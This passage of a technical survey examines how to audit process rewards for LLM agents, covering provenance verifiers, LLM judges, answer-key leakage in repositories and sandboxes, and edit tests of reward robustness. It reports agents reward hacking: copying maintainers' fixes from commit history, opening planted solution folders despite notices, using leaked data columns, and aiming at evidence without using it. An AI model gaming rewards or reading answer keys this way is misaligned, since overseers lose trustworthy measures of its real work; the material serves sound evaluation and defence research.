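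To keep the records an audit needs, *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (Huang and Huang, 2025) proposes storing an "evidence bundle" where the agent cannot write. The bundle contains the tool's arguments and outputs (or hashes of them), the test results and the verifier's version. The paper presents a design with a small prototype, not a tested system. The verifier's version is easy to forget, but without it, an auditor who reruns the tests and gets a different result can't tell whether the log was false or the tests have changed.

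### A reward can pass every check and still be undeserved

A correct record of where a claim came from (valid provenance) does not prove that the evidence supports the credit or that the step helped.

Suppose two of the three failing tests download a table of time zones, and the server was down at step 1 but back up by step 4. Both logs are genuine, two more tests pass, and 0.13 follows from the rule, but the edit did nothing. Or suppose the edit did repair the two tests, but at step 5 the agent deletes the new function and starts again. The step-4 reward passes the audit in both cases. To find the problem, someone has to rerun the old code or continue from step 3 without the edit.

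The audit catches evidence that is missing, invented, misplaced or late. Several recent training systems run some of these checks automatically and base the agent's reward on the results.

### Tying each sentence to a tool call

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, train an agent that answers questions about images with seven tools, among them text recognition, web search and a calculator. The agent attaches a provenance record to each sentence of its answer. The record names a tool call, the piece of its output that supports the sentence, and how the two are related: quotation, compression (a faithful summary) or inference. A verifier then gives each record three marks of 0 or 1 and multiplies them:

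$$v = v^{\text{turn}}\, v^{\text{src}}\, v^{\text{rel}}$$

The marks cover whether the cited call exists, whether the cited text comes from that call's output, and whether the claimed relation holds. In principle, a program could check the first two for text outputs by looking up the call and searching its output, but the third takes judgment.

One bad record spoils the whole answer. The gate $R_{\text{trace}}$ is 1 only if the output has the right structure and every record passes, and the credit for tool call $t$ is

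$$c_t = R_{\text{ans}}\, R_{\text{trace}}\, \min(1, n_t)$$

where $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $n_t$ is the number of valid records that cite call $t$. A useful search in an attempt that ends with a wrong answer therefore earns nothing. In effect, this is an outcome reward that goes only to the calls the answer cites.

In one case, an agent must find out when a manufacturer shown in a picture first entered motorcycle racing. The agent describes the image, runs text recognition and searches the web. Its answer cites the description for the manufacturer and the search for the date. No sentence cites the text recognition, so that call gets no credit. The reward for the whole attempt also depends on the share of calls that the answer cites. Here it is 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33, and it would be 1.5 without the text recognition call. The agent stopped making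 that call after reinforcement learning.

Because the rule is strict, a verifier error can remove the entire reward from a sound answer. An answer has about 2.6 records on average, so if the verifier wrongly rejected 5% of sound records, roughly 12% of fully sound answers would lose their reward.

On 2,550 test questions, the trained 8-billion-parameter model answered 78.2% correctly, against 70.9% for the same model trained only to imitate tool use. It also made 3,486 tool calls instead of 4,949. Part of the accuracy gain came before any reward was used, since training the model to imitate examples with provenance records had already brought accuracy to 73.6%. Removing the gate lowered accuracy to 74.6%, but the share of answers with fully traceable claims fell only from 93.6% to 91.7%. Removing the bonus for citing a larger share of calls lowered the traceable share more, to 87.3%. Neither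 ablation removes the step credit $c_t$ on its own, so the results don't show how much that credit contributed.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid record does not prove the model used the evidence. When they built their training data, they masked each cited piece of evidence and discarded the record if the answer and its provenance stayed the same, but the reward includes no such test. The masking filter and the others together kept about 60% of the candidates.

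### Scores that ignore the rest of the trajectory

A scorer can also be kept honest by limiting what it reads. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, a program first extracts artifacts from the trajectory. An artifact is an explicit object that a fixed rule can check, such as a quotation, an equation or a version of the code with its test run. Each gets a score

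$$v_j = V(c_j;\, \xi_j)$$

where $c_j$ is the artifact and $\xi_j$ contains only the task conditions and records that the check needs. Changing unrelated reasoning text, or the label that says whether the final answer was right, leaves $v_j$ as it was.

The verifier assigns each score to the step that produced the artifact. With $q_t$ for the weighted sum of the scores at step $t$, the reward is

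$$r_t = w\,\mathbf{1}[t=T]\,E + (1-w)\,q_t$$

where $E$ is the outcome reward, which goes to the last step $T$. Training uses only the outcome for the first 50 updates and then draws a random $w$ between 0 and 1 for each group of attempts.

The independence holds for $v_j$ but not entirely for $q_t$, because the weights can depend on the other artifacts in the trajectory. If four checks shared the weight equally and the agent added a calculation elsewhere that needed a fifth check, each check's weight would drop from 0.25 to 0.20. When a step's reward changes, an auditor should look at the weights before looking for a fault in the verifier.

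A step fails a check if the check applies but the evidence for it is missing. If no check applies, the verifier leaves the step out of the normalization, because a 0 would make it look like a failure.

By design, the rules establish fairly little. For code, the verifier reruns the recorded tests on the recorded version and compares the outputs. At step 4 of the date parser, this would confirm that the log with one failure is genuine, but not that the edit was good. For mathematics, the verifier checks only arithmetic. In one example, the task is to add the tenth terms of four number sequences. The line 4 × 4 + 9 × 18 = 178 passes, but 4 × 4 + 10 × 18 = 196 would also pass, even though it uses the wrong formula.

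These modest checks still helped. The table gives the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 46.8% |
| Matching the annotated evidence, without the outcome | 47.3% |
| Outcome only | 57.7% |
| Outcome and a language-model judge | 58.3% |
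| Outcome and the plug-and-play verifier | 60.2% |
| Outcome and matching the annotated evidence | 61.4% |

In the second row, the agent earned rewards only for matching the sentences that human annotators had marked as supporting each answer, and it hardly improved at answering. So even rewarding an agent for finding the right evidence is a poor substitute for rewarding correct answers. The differences between the verifier and the alternatives are less certain, because the training settings list a single random seed. On a visual mathematics benchmark, the judge did slightly better than the verifier (35.2% against 34.5%). There, the rules could confirm that a cropped image was genuine, but not that the agent had read it correctly.

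### Crediting the step that found the evidence first

If several steps involve the same evidence, there has to be a rule for which of them gets the credit. One of the plug-and-play examples asks which animated film features a song by the singer Leah McFall. The agent's first search returns the decisive sentence, but no check applies to that step. The process rewards go to the second search and the final answer, which cite the sentence. The first search gets credit only indirectly, because the training method adds later rewards to the return of earlier steps.

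Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EG-GRPO*, give the credit to the first retrieval instead. They train web search agents on synthetic questions, each of which a generator built from a chain of facts. They keep these facts as a list of $K$ claims. After an attempt, a judge reads the tool results and finds, for each claim $c_k$, the first turn $\phi(c_k)$ whose results explicitly state it. The agent's own inferences don't count. A step earns the share of claims that it was the first to turn up:

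$$r_t = \frac{\left|\{c_k : \phi(c_k) = t\}\right|}{K}$$

One question about the journal that published a certain article on African literature comes with seven claims, including that a concert tour ended in 2012 and that it visited Europe. A search that finds both of these for the first time earns a reward of 2/7, or 0.29. Opening the same page again earns no reward.

*STAMP* (2026) had already traced credit to first exposure, but it started from the documents that an agent's answer cites. It gained 2.0, 5.5 and 3.0 percentage points over ordinary GRPO on three search benchmarks. *Dr.Credit* (2026) offers more direct support for rewarding only new evidence. When its scorer judged each page without a history of what the agent had already found, and so could reward the same fact repeatedly, results fell by an average of 3.0 points on three benchmarks.

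The list of claims is also a better basis than step position for comparing steps across attempts. Luo and colleagues compare steps that started from the same set of known claims. If there are too few of those, they compare steps with the same number of known claims, and failing that, all steps on the question. For each step, they compare a discounted sum of the step's own reward and later ones, so a search that leads to a discovery one step later still gets 95% of the credit.

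The claims are privileged information, like the hidden file list in *SWE-MILE*, and one claim in the example contains the answer, the journal's name. The list of claims probably leaves out much useful work. In a sample of attempts at 320 questions, the median correct attempt covered only 42% of the claims, compared with 26% for the median wrong attempt. Either agents often succeed without most of the listed facts, or the judge misses many of the facts they find. A step with a reward of 0 was therefore not necessarily useless.

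Averaged over five search benchmarks, EG-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO by 4.96 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 3.64 points with a 30-billion-parameter one. Nearly half of the smaller model's gain came from GAIA, where accuracy rose from 34.8% to 45.9%. EG-GRPO also beat Luo and colleagues' own runs of *STAMP*, by 4.1 and 1.5 points respectively. Doubling the step term's weight from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered the smaller model's GAIA score to 37.2%.

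### Looking for evidence and taking it in

A search can put the right page in front of an agent that then overlooks the fact it needed. Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, therefore score the search for evidence and its uptake separately. For each training question about an image, a teacher model writes a "necessary tool-evidence path" (NTEP) of $N$ steps. Each step has a goal, a suitable tool and the fact that the agent should take from the result. The agent never sees the path. A judge answers two yes-or-no questions about each call: whether the agent's stated intention and the call itself aim at one of the goals, and whether the agent's next piece of reasoning contains the required fact. With the published settings, the process reward is

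$$R = \frac{1}{N}\left(0.7\,H_{\text{info}} + 0.3\,H_{\text{goal}} - 0.3\,M - 0.1\,D\right)$$

where $H_{\text{info}}$ counts the facts taken in, $H_{\text{goal}}$ the goals aimed at, $M$ the calls that aim at no goal and $D$ the repeated calls for the same goal.

In one case, the question is when a game came out on the Nintendo Switch, and the necessary evidence is the release date. If that is the only step on the path, an agent that searches once and reads the result properly earns 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. An agent trained only on the goal terms found the date with its first search and then ran eight more. The full formula would have deducted at least 0.1 for each extra search.

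When the agent was trained on goals alone, the process reward climbed to about 1.6 while the answers collapsed, and accuracy on search questions ended at 34.6%, against 59.4% with the full reward. This is reward hacking, because the agent had learned to aim at evidence without using it. Another run kept the credit for uptake and dropped only the penalty for repeats. Its answers did not collapse, so the uptake credit seems to have prevented the collapse.

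The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3% on seven benchmarks, against 68.3% for the strongest comparable agent, and made fewer tool calls. The reward's effect on accuracy may be smaller than this difference suggests, because in the ablation a model trained on answers alone reached 69.6% and one trained with the full reward reached 69.7%, though on different training data. The clearer gain is fewer tool calls, with 1.55 per question instead of 3.11.

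The judge assesses each call separately, but training adds its decisions into one number for the attempt, so the update doesn't single out the call that earned the credit. Both of the judge's questions also rely on what the agent wrote in its reasoning. To assess uptake, the judge compares that reasoning with the required fact, and the definition doesn't mention the tool's output. An agent that stated the release date from memory after an unhelpful search might pass, so an auditor should also look for the date in the search result.

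### How reliable the judges are

*TRACER*, EG-GRPO and NTEP all use a language model to judge support. Luo and colleagues had people check their model's judgments on 67 claims from 10 randomly chosen trajectories. In 91.0% of cases, the model correctly judged whether the retrieved text supported a claim, and in 94.0% it correctly identified the first citation that supported it.

This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. With six wrong decisions out of 67, the true accuracy could be anywhere between about 82% and 96% if the claims were independent. Claims from the same trajectory are not independent, so the range is probably wider. Estimating an accuracy of 90% to within five points would take about 140 independent claims. The check also doesn't separate false credit from missed credit, and false credit would matter more to an auditor.

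Long and colleagues report that their judge agreed with a human in 97 of 100 cases, but these cases cover the scoring of final answers and the labels used to analyze tool use. The audit did not test the decisions about goals and uptake that produce the reward.

The largest test is *AgentProcessBench*, in which Fan and colleagues had 20 models label the same steps that human experts had labeled. This is harder than matching a page to a listed claim because the judge must determine what counts as progress without a list. The table shows selected results. Its last row is for a judge that approves every step, estimated from the benchmark's published label shares.

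| Judge | Correct step labels | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking (best) | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct (worst) | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| +1 for every step | about 63% | – |

Eight of the 20 models scored 60% or less, which is worse than they would have done by approving every step. For comparison, two human annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps before discussing their differences. Stronger models released since then may well do better.

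Step accuracy overstates a judge's ability even more when errors are rare. In CUAStepBench, a newer set of 278 computer-use tasks from *SeekJudge* (2026), only about 500 of some 5,000 labeled steps are wrong, so a judge that approved every step would be right 90% of the time. *SeekJudge* therefore measures how well a judge finds the wrong steps.

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan and colleagues examined the errors of the best model and of the Qwen model in the table, and found that both gave +1 too often. An auditor with time for only a few spot checks should probably check the positive scores. Neutral steps were the hardest to score, and the judges often mistook them for progress. Fan and colleagues say this is partly because the usefulness of such a step, for example a search that narrows things down, often becomes clear only later. Their instructions forbid the judge to use hindsight, which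 makes these steps harder to score. On the longest quarter of the trajectories, accuracy in locating the first error fell by 11 to 22 points, depending on the model.

Judgments of this quality can still help choose between finished attempts. Given eight attempts at each GAIA question, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking picked a correct one 56.6% of the time when it judged only the final result, and 64.2% when it also used its own step labels. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have scored 77.4%.

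## Searching the workspace for answer keys

Suppose that at step 2 of the date parser example, the agent lists the repository's commits instead of searching for the parser's file, and finds the maintainers' fix among them. It copies the change into the parser and reruns the tests, which all pass. A reward for that edit can pass every check an auditor runs on the record, even though the agent did not work out the repair. To catch this, the auditor has to look at what else the agent could read.

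*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case in bluemonday, a Go library that strips dangerous code from HTML. The bug description suggested a regression, meaning that something that used to work had broken. Before editing anything, the agent searched the repository's history for the original fix. It found an older commit with the same change that the current bug needed and followed it almost line for line. Its patch passed both the developer's test and a proof-of-concept attack. The default set-up deletes the repository's history, but this run used a variant that kept all of it.

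A developer with the same bug would probably look for an existing repair too, and nobody would object. Whether the step deserves credit depends on what the reward is for. If it is meant to teach the agent to work out repairs, crediting this step instead teaches it to look for existing ones, which a new bug won't have.

### Repository history

Benchmarks mostly use bugs that maintainers have already fixed, so a full copy of the repository contains the fix unless someone removes it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a simple test of how much access to the fix helps an agent. The test compares success rates on two copies of the repository with identical files, one with the later history and one without.

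*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for eight models on 300 tasks. Before the cleanup, the tasks' containers held the reference fixes, and an agent could find the right commit using a pull request number in the task description. None of the models solved more tasks after the cleanup. Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points (24 tasks), Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. Each model had only one run per condition, so a drop of 2 points could be chance, but chance is a poor explanation for why none of the eight scores rose.

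The cleanup is easy to get wrong. The software that built those containers had removed the link to the remote repository but left the local history intact. Deleting branch names isn't enough either, because anyone with a commit's identifier can still open it. *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares code-search tools on 91 tasks. To keep later commits out of reach, its setup deletes their stored data, checks that none remains, and aborts the run if any does. This check stopped 12 runs.

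Bhola and colleagues then searched 386 saved trajectories and found five more leaks. In each, the agent had opened an old commit that changed a file it was supposed to repair. The cleanup could not have prevented this, since these commits predate the bug and are part of the task. They excluded all five runs, whether or not the agent had succeeded, and published the command that opened the commit in each. This rule is strict, because an old commit can touch the right file without containing the answer. The exclusions changed their headline results by at most one percentage point.

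### Isolating the grader's material during training

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on an agent model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes similar precautions for reinforcement learning. For coding tasks, the developers reduce each repository's history to a single commit and remove links to remote copies. They keep the reference patch, the held-out tests and the names of the scoring tests out of the workspace. Where necessary, they leave out task identifiers that would reveal the original bug report. The grader restores the official test files after the agent stops. If a grading file is missing or the test run crashes, the developers record an infrastructure error rather than a task failure.

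They also keep penalties for process errors apart from the outcome verdict. An annotator marks individual messages that contain a clear-cut error, such as malformed output or a repeated tool call. Each message $k$ in attempt $i$ has a weight $w_{i,k}$ between −1 and 1, and its advantage is

$$\tilde A_{i,k} = \begin{cases} w_{i,k}\,A_i & \text{if } A_i > 0\\ A_i & \text{if } A_i \le 0 \end{cases}$$

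where $A_i$ is the advantage of the whole attempt. The successful date parser attempt had an advantage of 1.5. If step 2 contained an invalid tool call with a weight of 0, that step's advantage would drop to 0, and with a weight of −0.5 it would drop to −0.75. Unmarked steps would keep 1.5, and every step of a failed attempt would keep its −0.5.

The penalty never changes the outcome reward, so an auditor can treat that reward as a measure of task success alone. But *Intern-S2-Preview* does not list reading an answer key as a process error. If the cleanup missed a fix, the step that opened it would keep the full 1.5.

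### Building a visibility table

Besides repository history, an agent can find an answer in a solution field that a template copies into the prompt, a grading script in a neighboring folder, or a tolerance (how far a numerical answer may be from the reference). An auditor can check for all of these with a visibility table, which has a row for each piece of information in the task and a column for each party that might read it: the agent, the process scorer and the final verifier.

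The agent's column takes the most work. A prompt template doesn't show what ends up in the prompt, so the auditor should read finished prompts. The auditor should also open the sandbox with the agent's permissions, list every readable file, and go through everything the environment returns, including error messages.

SciThèque, the collection of 1,686 data-analysis tasks in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, is a useful example because its documentation separates what the agent sees from what the verifier uses. Each task pairs a hypothesis with a dataset, and a hidden graph records the steps the agent is expected to take. The table below divides the verifier's side into its two roles.

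| Information | Agent | Process scorer | Final verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis, instructions and data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's code and its output | Yes | Yes | Through the list of completed steps |
| Whether a turn was accepted | Yes, after each turn | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden graph and list of completed steps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reference values and tolerances | No | Yes, in the graph's records | Yes |

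For the last row, the documentation assigns reference answers to final scoring, but the hidden graph's records also have fields for reference values and tolerances, so the process scorer can read them too. The scorer still derives the relevant quantities from the results of the agent's code, so a turn that prints the right p-value without fitting a model gets no reward.

The row about accepted turns shows a less obvious way for answers to leak. After each turn, the agent learns whether its action matched a hidden step. With up to 30 turns, it can try analyses until the verifier accepts one, and so work out part of the hidden order during the attempt. This reveals far less than an open answer key, but an auditor who checked only prompts and files would miss it.

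### Reading a verifier trace

In one published SciThèque trace, the question is whether cases of flu-like illness in one age group help predict total cases a week later. The hidden graph has ten analysis steps, and the final submission counts as an eleventh, so each accepted turn earns 1/11, or 0.09. At turn 4, the agent fits a model and sees a p-value of 9.38 × 10⁻²⁶ and a notice that the verifier accepted the turn. The verifier's side of the trace also names the matching step, "fit_temporal_model", which the agent never sees. With both sides of all eleven turns, an auditor can compare each 0.09 reward with the observation from that turn.

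The reward is for producing the evidence, whatever it shows. At turn 6, the agent checks whether the model's errors are independent. The test gives a p-value of 0 and a week-to-week autocorrelation of 0.96, which would normally suggest that the model has missed much of the pattern in the data. The turn still earns 0.09 because the agent ran the diagnostic and reported it. The verifier later accepts the submission.

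Ten domain experts reviewed the rules for these graphs, including the required diagnostics and the order of the steps. They did not review agents' attempts, so their approval doesn't show how often the verifier accepts a bad turn.

### What a leakage scan can find

A leakage scan searches the text that reaches the agent for strings that should be hidden from it. The SciThèque scan found no matches in any of the 1,686 prompts or in the 5,620 example trajectories that the developers used for supervised training before reinforcement learning. It searched the prompts for reference values, tolerances, names of hidden steps, and markers from the checking code or the trajectory generator. It searched the trajectories for the same things except reference values, which a correct analysis would often print anyway.

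This result is weaker than it looks. The pipeline discards prompts and trajectories that fail a leakage audit, so a final scan of the rest should find nothing. The number discarded would be a better measure of how often leaks arise. A scan for exact strings can also miss a paraphrase, such as "about five and a third" for 5.33. The reported scan does not cover attempts during reinforcement learning, when an agent might open a file that no prompt mentions.

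The developers also compared fingerprints of their 2,461 training data files with those of the files in the three benchmarks they used for evaluation, and found no copies. Direct reuse of benchmark files therefore does not explain the advantage of step rewards on DataSciBench, a benchmark of data-science tasks. The model succeeded there 56.3% of the time after training with the step rewards, compared with 49.5% after ordinary GRPO from the same supervised start.

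### Data recorded too late

An answer can also be in data that the agent has permission to read. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that build models to predict deaths in hospital. In the main experiment, which uses synthetic patient records, the model must make its prediction at admission, but the data also include the length of the stay, the procedures performed and complications that arose later. A model that needs these columns is useless at admission, yet adding one produces a real observation, namely a better validation score. A process reward for improving that score would therefore reward the agent for using leaked information.

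This can happen without a language model. A simple algorithm that keeps adding whichever column most improves the score chose all three leaking columns in all ten runs. Its average precision–recall score, which measures how well a model picks out rare cases, was 0.47 with the leaking columns and 0.29 without them.

LeakBench's check depends on when the information was recorded. Each column's availability label is 1 if its information exists by the time of prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature that combines several columns gets the lowest of their labels, so one late column disqualifies it. The check also rejects combined features whose sources the agent has not declared.

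Bao and colleagues ran agents under four conditions, with ten versions of the synthetic task in each. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent used a leaking feature, with the 95% interval for the true rate.

| Condition | DeepSeek V3 (August 2026) | GPT-4o (August 2026) | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | GPT-6-astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the validation score | 10/10 (69–100%) | 10/10 (69–100%) | 10/10 (69–100%) | 10/10 (69–100%) |
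| Predict at admission and use no later information | 9/10 (55–100%) | 4/10 (12–74%) | 0/10 (0–31%) | 0/10 (0–31%) |
| The same, with a warning that a verifier will check | 5/10 (19–81%) | 0/10 (0–31%) | – | – |
| Feedback from the verifier and a chance to revise | 0/10 (0–31%) | 0/10 (0–31%) | – | – |

In the August runs, the explicit instruction was unreliable, and verifier feedback was the only condition in which neither agent leaked. GPT-4o had already stopped leaking with the warning. The newer models leaked every time without the instruction and never with it, so the August finding does not apply to them. The August finding is also harder to check because Bao and colleagues have no raw trajectories from those runs. They did not repeat the last two conditions in September.

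The intervals are wide. Zero leaks in ten runs is compatible with a true leak rate as high as 31%, and it would take 72 runs without a leak to bring the upper limit below 5%. Verifier feedback worked, but that doesn't show that an agent has to do the repair, since a fixed program that dropped the flagged columns and refitted the model removed the leak in all ten runs.

Column names are a poor guide to leaks. When Bao and colleagues renamed the columns, a filter with a list of forbidden names went from catching the leak in all ten runs to catching it in none, while the availability check still caught all ten. But that check relies on the sources the agent declares, so a false declaration gets through. An auditor should therefore work out the sources from the code the agent ran.

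### Planting an answer key on purpose

If an audit finds no leaks, either there are none or the audit can't detect them. A positive control, a set of cases with known leaks, can distinguish the two. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a general method of building known shortcuts into an environment so that a program can determine with certainty whether an agent used one.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies the method to 89 command-line tasks. Each task's solution and tests are in a folder with a notice not to explore it, and a monitor logs every access to the planted files. Five agents, tested with five versions of the prompt, accessed the files in 359 of 2,183 completed runs (16.4%). A general instruction to avoid hacks roughly halved the rate for four agents but raised it for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 47.7% to 59.8%.

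An auditor can use such runs to test the audit. The access log shows which runs had a leak, so the auditor can count how many of them the leakage scan misses and how many of the steps that opened the key earned a positive process reward. Early steps deserve attention because half of the first accesses under the general instruction came in the first quarter of the trajectory. The monitor covers only the planted files, so agents may have taken other shortcuts that it didn't record. A labeled folder is also easy to search for, so a scan that catches every planted access may still miss a fix in an old commit.

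Shortcuts in the data need a different control. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants them in three machine-learning tasks. In one, many rows come from the same source, such as a device, and each source has its own offset that the other columns do not predict. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up the offset instead of predicting the value. This lookup fails on a hidden test that contains only new sources. Language-model judges classed 57.1% of runs across seven agents as reward hacking. A rule in the prompt against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

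In the tasks scored by prediction error, the median gap between public and hidden results was 1.005 for the runs classed as hacking and 0.012 for the rest. The judges had seen the hidden results, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their labels. But an auditor can use the gap without a judge by running the hidden test on the model saved after each step. If a step earned a reward for improving the public score but the hidden score did not improve, the reward was probably for a shortcut.

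## Editing a logged trajectory to see what the reward prefers

An auditor can test a reward by planting a violation in a finished trajectory, much as planting an answer key tests whether an audit can find a leak. The auditor copies a logged trajectory, breaks exactly one rule in the copy, scores both versions and checks whether the edited one scores lower. This requires access to the scorer, but no training and often no new attempts at the task.

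In the date parser example, the reward of 0.13 at step 4 is based on that step's test log. Suppose the auditor replaces this log with another attempt's log, which also shows one failure, and changes nothing else. If the step still earns 0.13, the scorer counts failures without checking which attempt the log came from. The auditor could not have learned this by reading the original record, because it cites the right log.

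The difference between the two scores is the paired margin:

$$M = R(\tilde\tau) - R(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the logged trajectory and $\tilde\tau$ is the edited copy. If the edit breaks a rule, the margin $M$ should be negative. A positive margin means that the violation raises the reward, and a margin of zero also counts as a failure of the reward. The attack success rate is the share of pairs with $M \ge 0$. A related measure, selection error, is how often a verifier ranks the worse of two outputs higher. For a harmless edit, such as rewording, the margin should be close to zero.

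Good and bad trajectories usually differ in many ways, so comparing their average rewards can mislead. If agents cite badly mainly on hard questions, trajectories with bad citations may have a low average reward only because their answers are wrong. An edited copy has the same question, answer and searches as the original, so only the violation can have changed the score.

### Why a tie counts as a failure

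A tie means the agent neither gains nor loses reward from the violation, so training does not correct an agent that has picked up the habit for some other reason.

In an AppWorld task discussed in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026), the agent has to request money from coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last call, so one coworker gets the same request twice. The tests still pass because they match new requests to coworkers but don't count them. Three published training methods, including the outcome-only method of Pu and colleagues, compute their rewards from such tests and would give full reward to the trajectory with the duplicate request.

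Agents make this mistake unprompted. In 29 of the 249 released baseline runs that create a payment request, the agent sent the same request twice. All 29 runs failed, so none passed undeservedly, but in 20 of them the failed checks did not concern the repeated request.

A tie between the original and edited runs is a fault in the reward only if the edit did damage. Abrich repeated the last write in 48 tasks, and the tests passed 39 of the edited runs. A separate database check showed that in 33 of these the repeat had added no counted change, for instance because the app ignored it. The other six were confirmed failures, from two task templates. With one added assertion per template to count the new records, the tests rejected all six duplicates and still passed the correct runs.

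A tie can also mean that the edit never reached the scorer. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a customer-support agent. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, and flagged the clean originals just as often because its input was identical. When the same model was given every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. An auditor who finds a tie should therefore check what reached the scorer before attributing the tie to the scoring rule.

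### Three edits to a search agent's trajectory

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, applied the method to a reward for search agents, which answer a question and cite passages from a fixed collection. The reward is one number for the whole trajectory, but the test would work the same way on a single step. The base reward is

$$R_0 = (1.15a + 1.05g + 0.30c) - (0.80v + 0.55h + 0.04t + 0.004\ell)$$

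where $a$ is answer quality, $g$ is the grounding of the citations, $c$ measures whether the output meets its constraints, $t$ is tool cost, $v$ is the number of invalid actions and $\ell$ is length. The term $h$ is the share of seven warning flags that are on, such as a flag for repeated queries.

Three detectors check for specific violations. Each is 1 if the violation is present and 0 otherwise, and each can carry its own penalty on top of the base reward:

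- **No search** (penalty 1.6): the agent gives an answer without having searched.
- **Unretrieved passage** (penalty 1.2): the agent cites a real passage from the collection that none of its searches returned.
- **Invented passage** (penalty 1.0): the agent cites a passage that does not exist.

Each detector has a corresponding edit. The first edit deletes all searches and their results but keeps the answer and the citations. This also triggers the second detector, because the agent no longer has retrieved passages to cite. The other two edits replace one citation, either with a real passage that the agent never retrieved or with an invented identifier. To choose the real passage, a program ranks up to eight candidates by the words they share with the question and the agent's answer. The program has no access to the correct answer or to the benchmark's list of supporting passages.

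The main test used logged trajectories from Qwen3-8B on 600 questions from HotpotQA and two similar sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. A trajectory was eligible for an edit only if the edit triggered the intended detectors and left the others unchanged. This rule excluded trajectories that already contained the violation, because the edit would have changed nothing and a tie in reward would have been meaningless. All three edits were eligible for 593 of the questions.

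The table gives the attack success rates. "Top candidate" is the passage that the program ranked first, and "worst of eight" is the candidate that earned the highest reward. The last column is the average margin for the "worst of eight" candidate.

| Reward | Searches deleted | Invented passage | Unretrieved passage, top candidate | Unretrieved passage, worst of eight | Mean margin, worst of eight |
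|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 0% | 0% | 4.30% | 6.66% | −0.489 |
| Base and unretrieved-passage penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | −1.689 |
| Base and all three penalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | −1.689 |
| Full set of penalties | 0% | 0% | 1.69% | 3.37% | −2.132 |

The base reward fell whenever an edit deleted the searches or invented a passage. Deleting the searches reduces the penalty for tool use, but it also triggers warning flags that lower the reward by more. A reward based only on the answer was the same before and after every edit, and adding a penalty for tool use made that reward rise when the searches were deleted.

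The base reward penalized the use of an unretrieved passage too weakly. One of its seven flags covers this violation, but a single flag lowers the reward by only 0.55/7, or about 0.08, and a lucky swap can gain more than that in grounding. With the separate penalty of 1.2, none of the edits succeeded. Liu and colleagues tested all eight combinations of the three penalties. The success rate was zero whenever the unretrieved-passage penalty was included and 6.66% otherwise, so the other two penalties had no effect on these edits.

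The true rate could be above zero even with no successes in 593 questions. If it were $p$, the chance of seeing no success would be $(1-p)^{593}$. This falls to 5% at $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/593}$, or 0.50%, which is the upper bound that Liu and colleagues report. The bound applies only to edits generated in this way from similar trajectories.

The size of the penalty also matters. At a quarter of its full strength, 4.0% of the worst-case edits still succeeded, and at half strength, 3.2% did. The largest gain from any edit under the base reward was about 0.81, so any penalty above that is enough to stop the edits on these pairs.

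### How an extra penalty can help the violation

The full set in the last row contains all three penalties and several more, such as a penalty for repeated queries. It has the most negative average margin in the table, but more edits succeed with it than with the single added penalty. This happens because an edit can remove an old violation while adding a new one.

One of the extra penalties subtracts 0.8 from the reward when the agent cites a passage that is not on the benchmark's list of supporting passages. Liu and colleagues show a MuSiQue trajectory that originally incurred this penalty. The edit removed the penalty by replacing the citation with one to a passage the agent had never retrieved. The table compares the two versions, assuming for simplicity that the original's base reward was 1.00.

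| Reward | Original | Edited copy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 1.00 | 1.81 | +0.81 |
| With 1.2 off for an unretrieved passage | 1.00 | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| With another 0.8 off for a passage not on the list | 0.20 | 0.61 | +0.41 |

The second penalty lowers only the original, because only the original still has that fault. In general, with a set $S$ of penalties of size $\lambda_j$ and detectors $f_j$, the margin is

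$$M_S = M_0 - \sum_{j\in S}\lambda_j\,\big[f_j(\tilde\tau) - f_j(\tau)\big]$$

where $M_0$ is the margin under the base reward. If the edit switches detector $j$ on, the bracket is +1 and the penalty works as intended. If the edit switches it off, the bracket is −1 and the penalty raises the margin. Adding penalties is safe only if the edits never switch any of the added detectors off.

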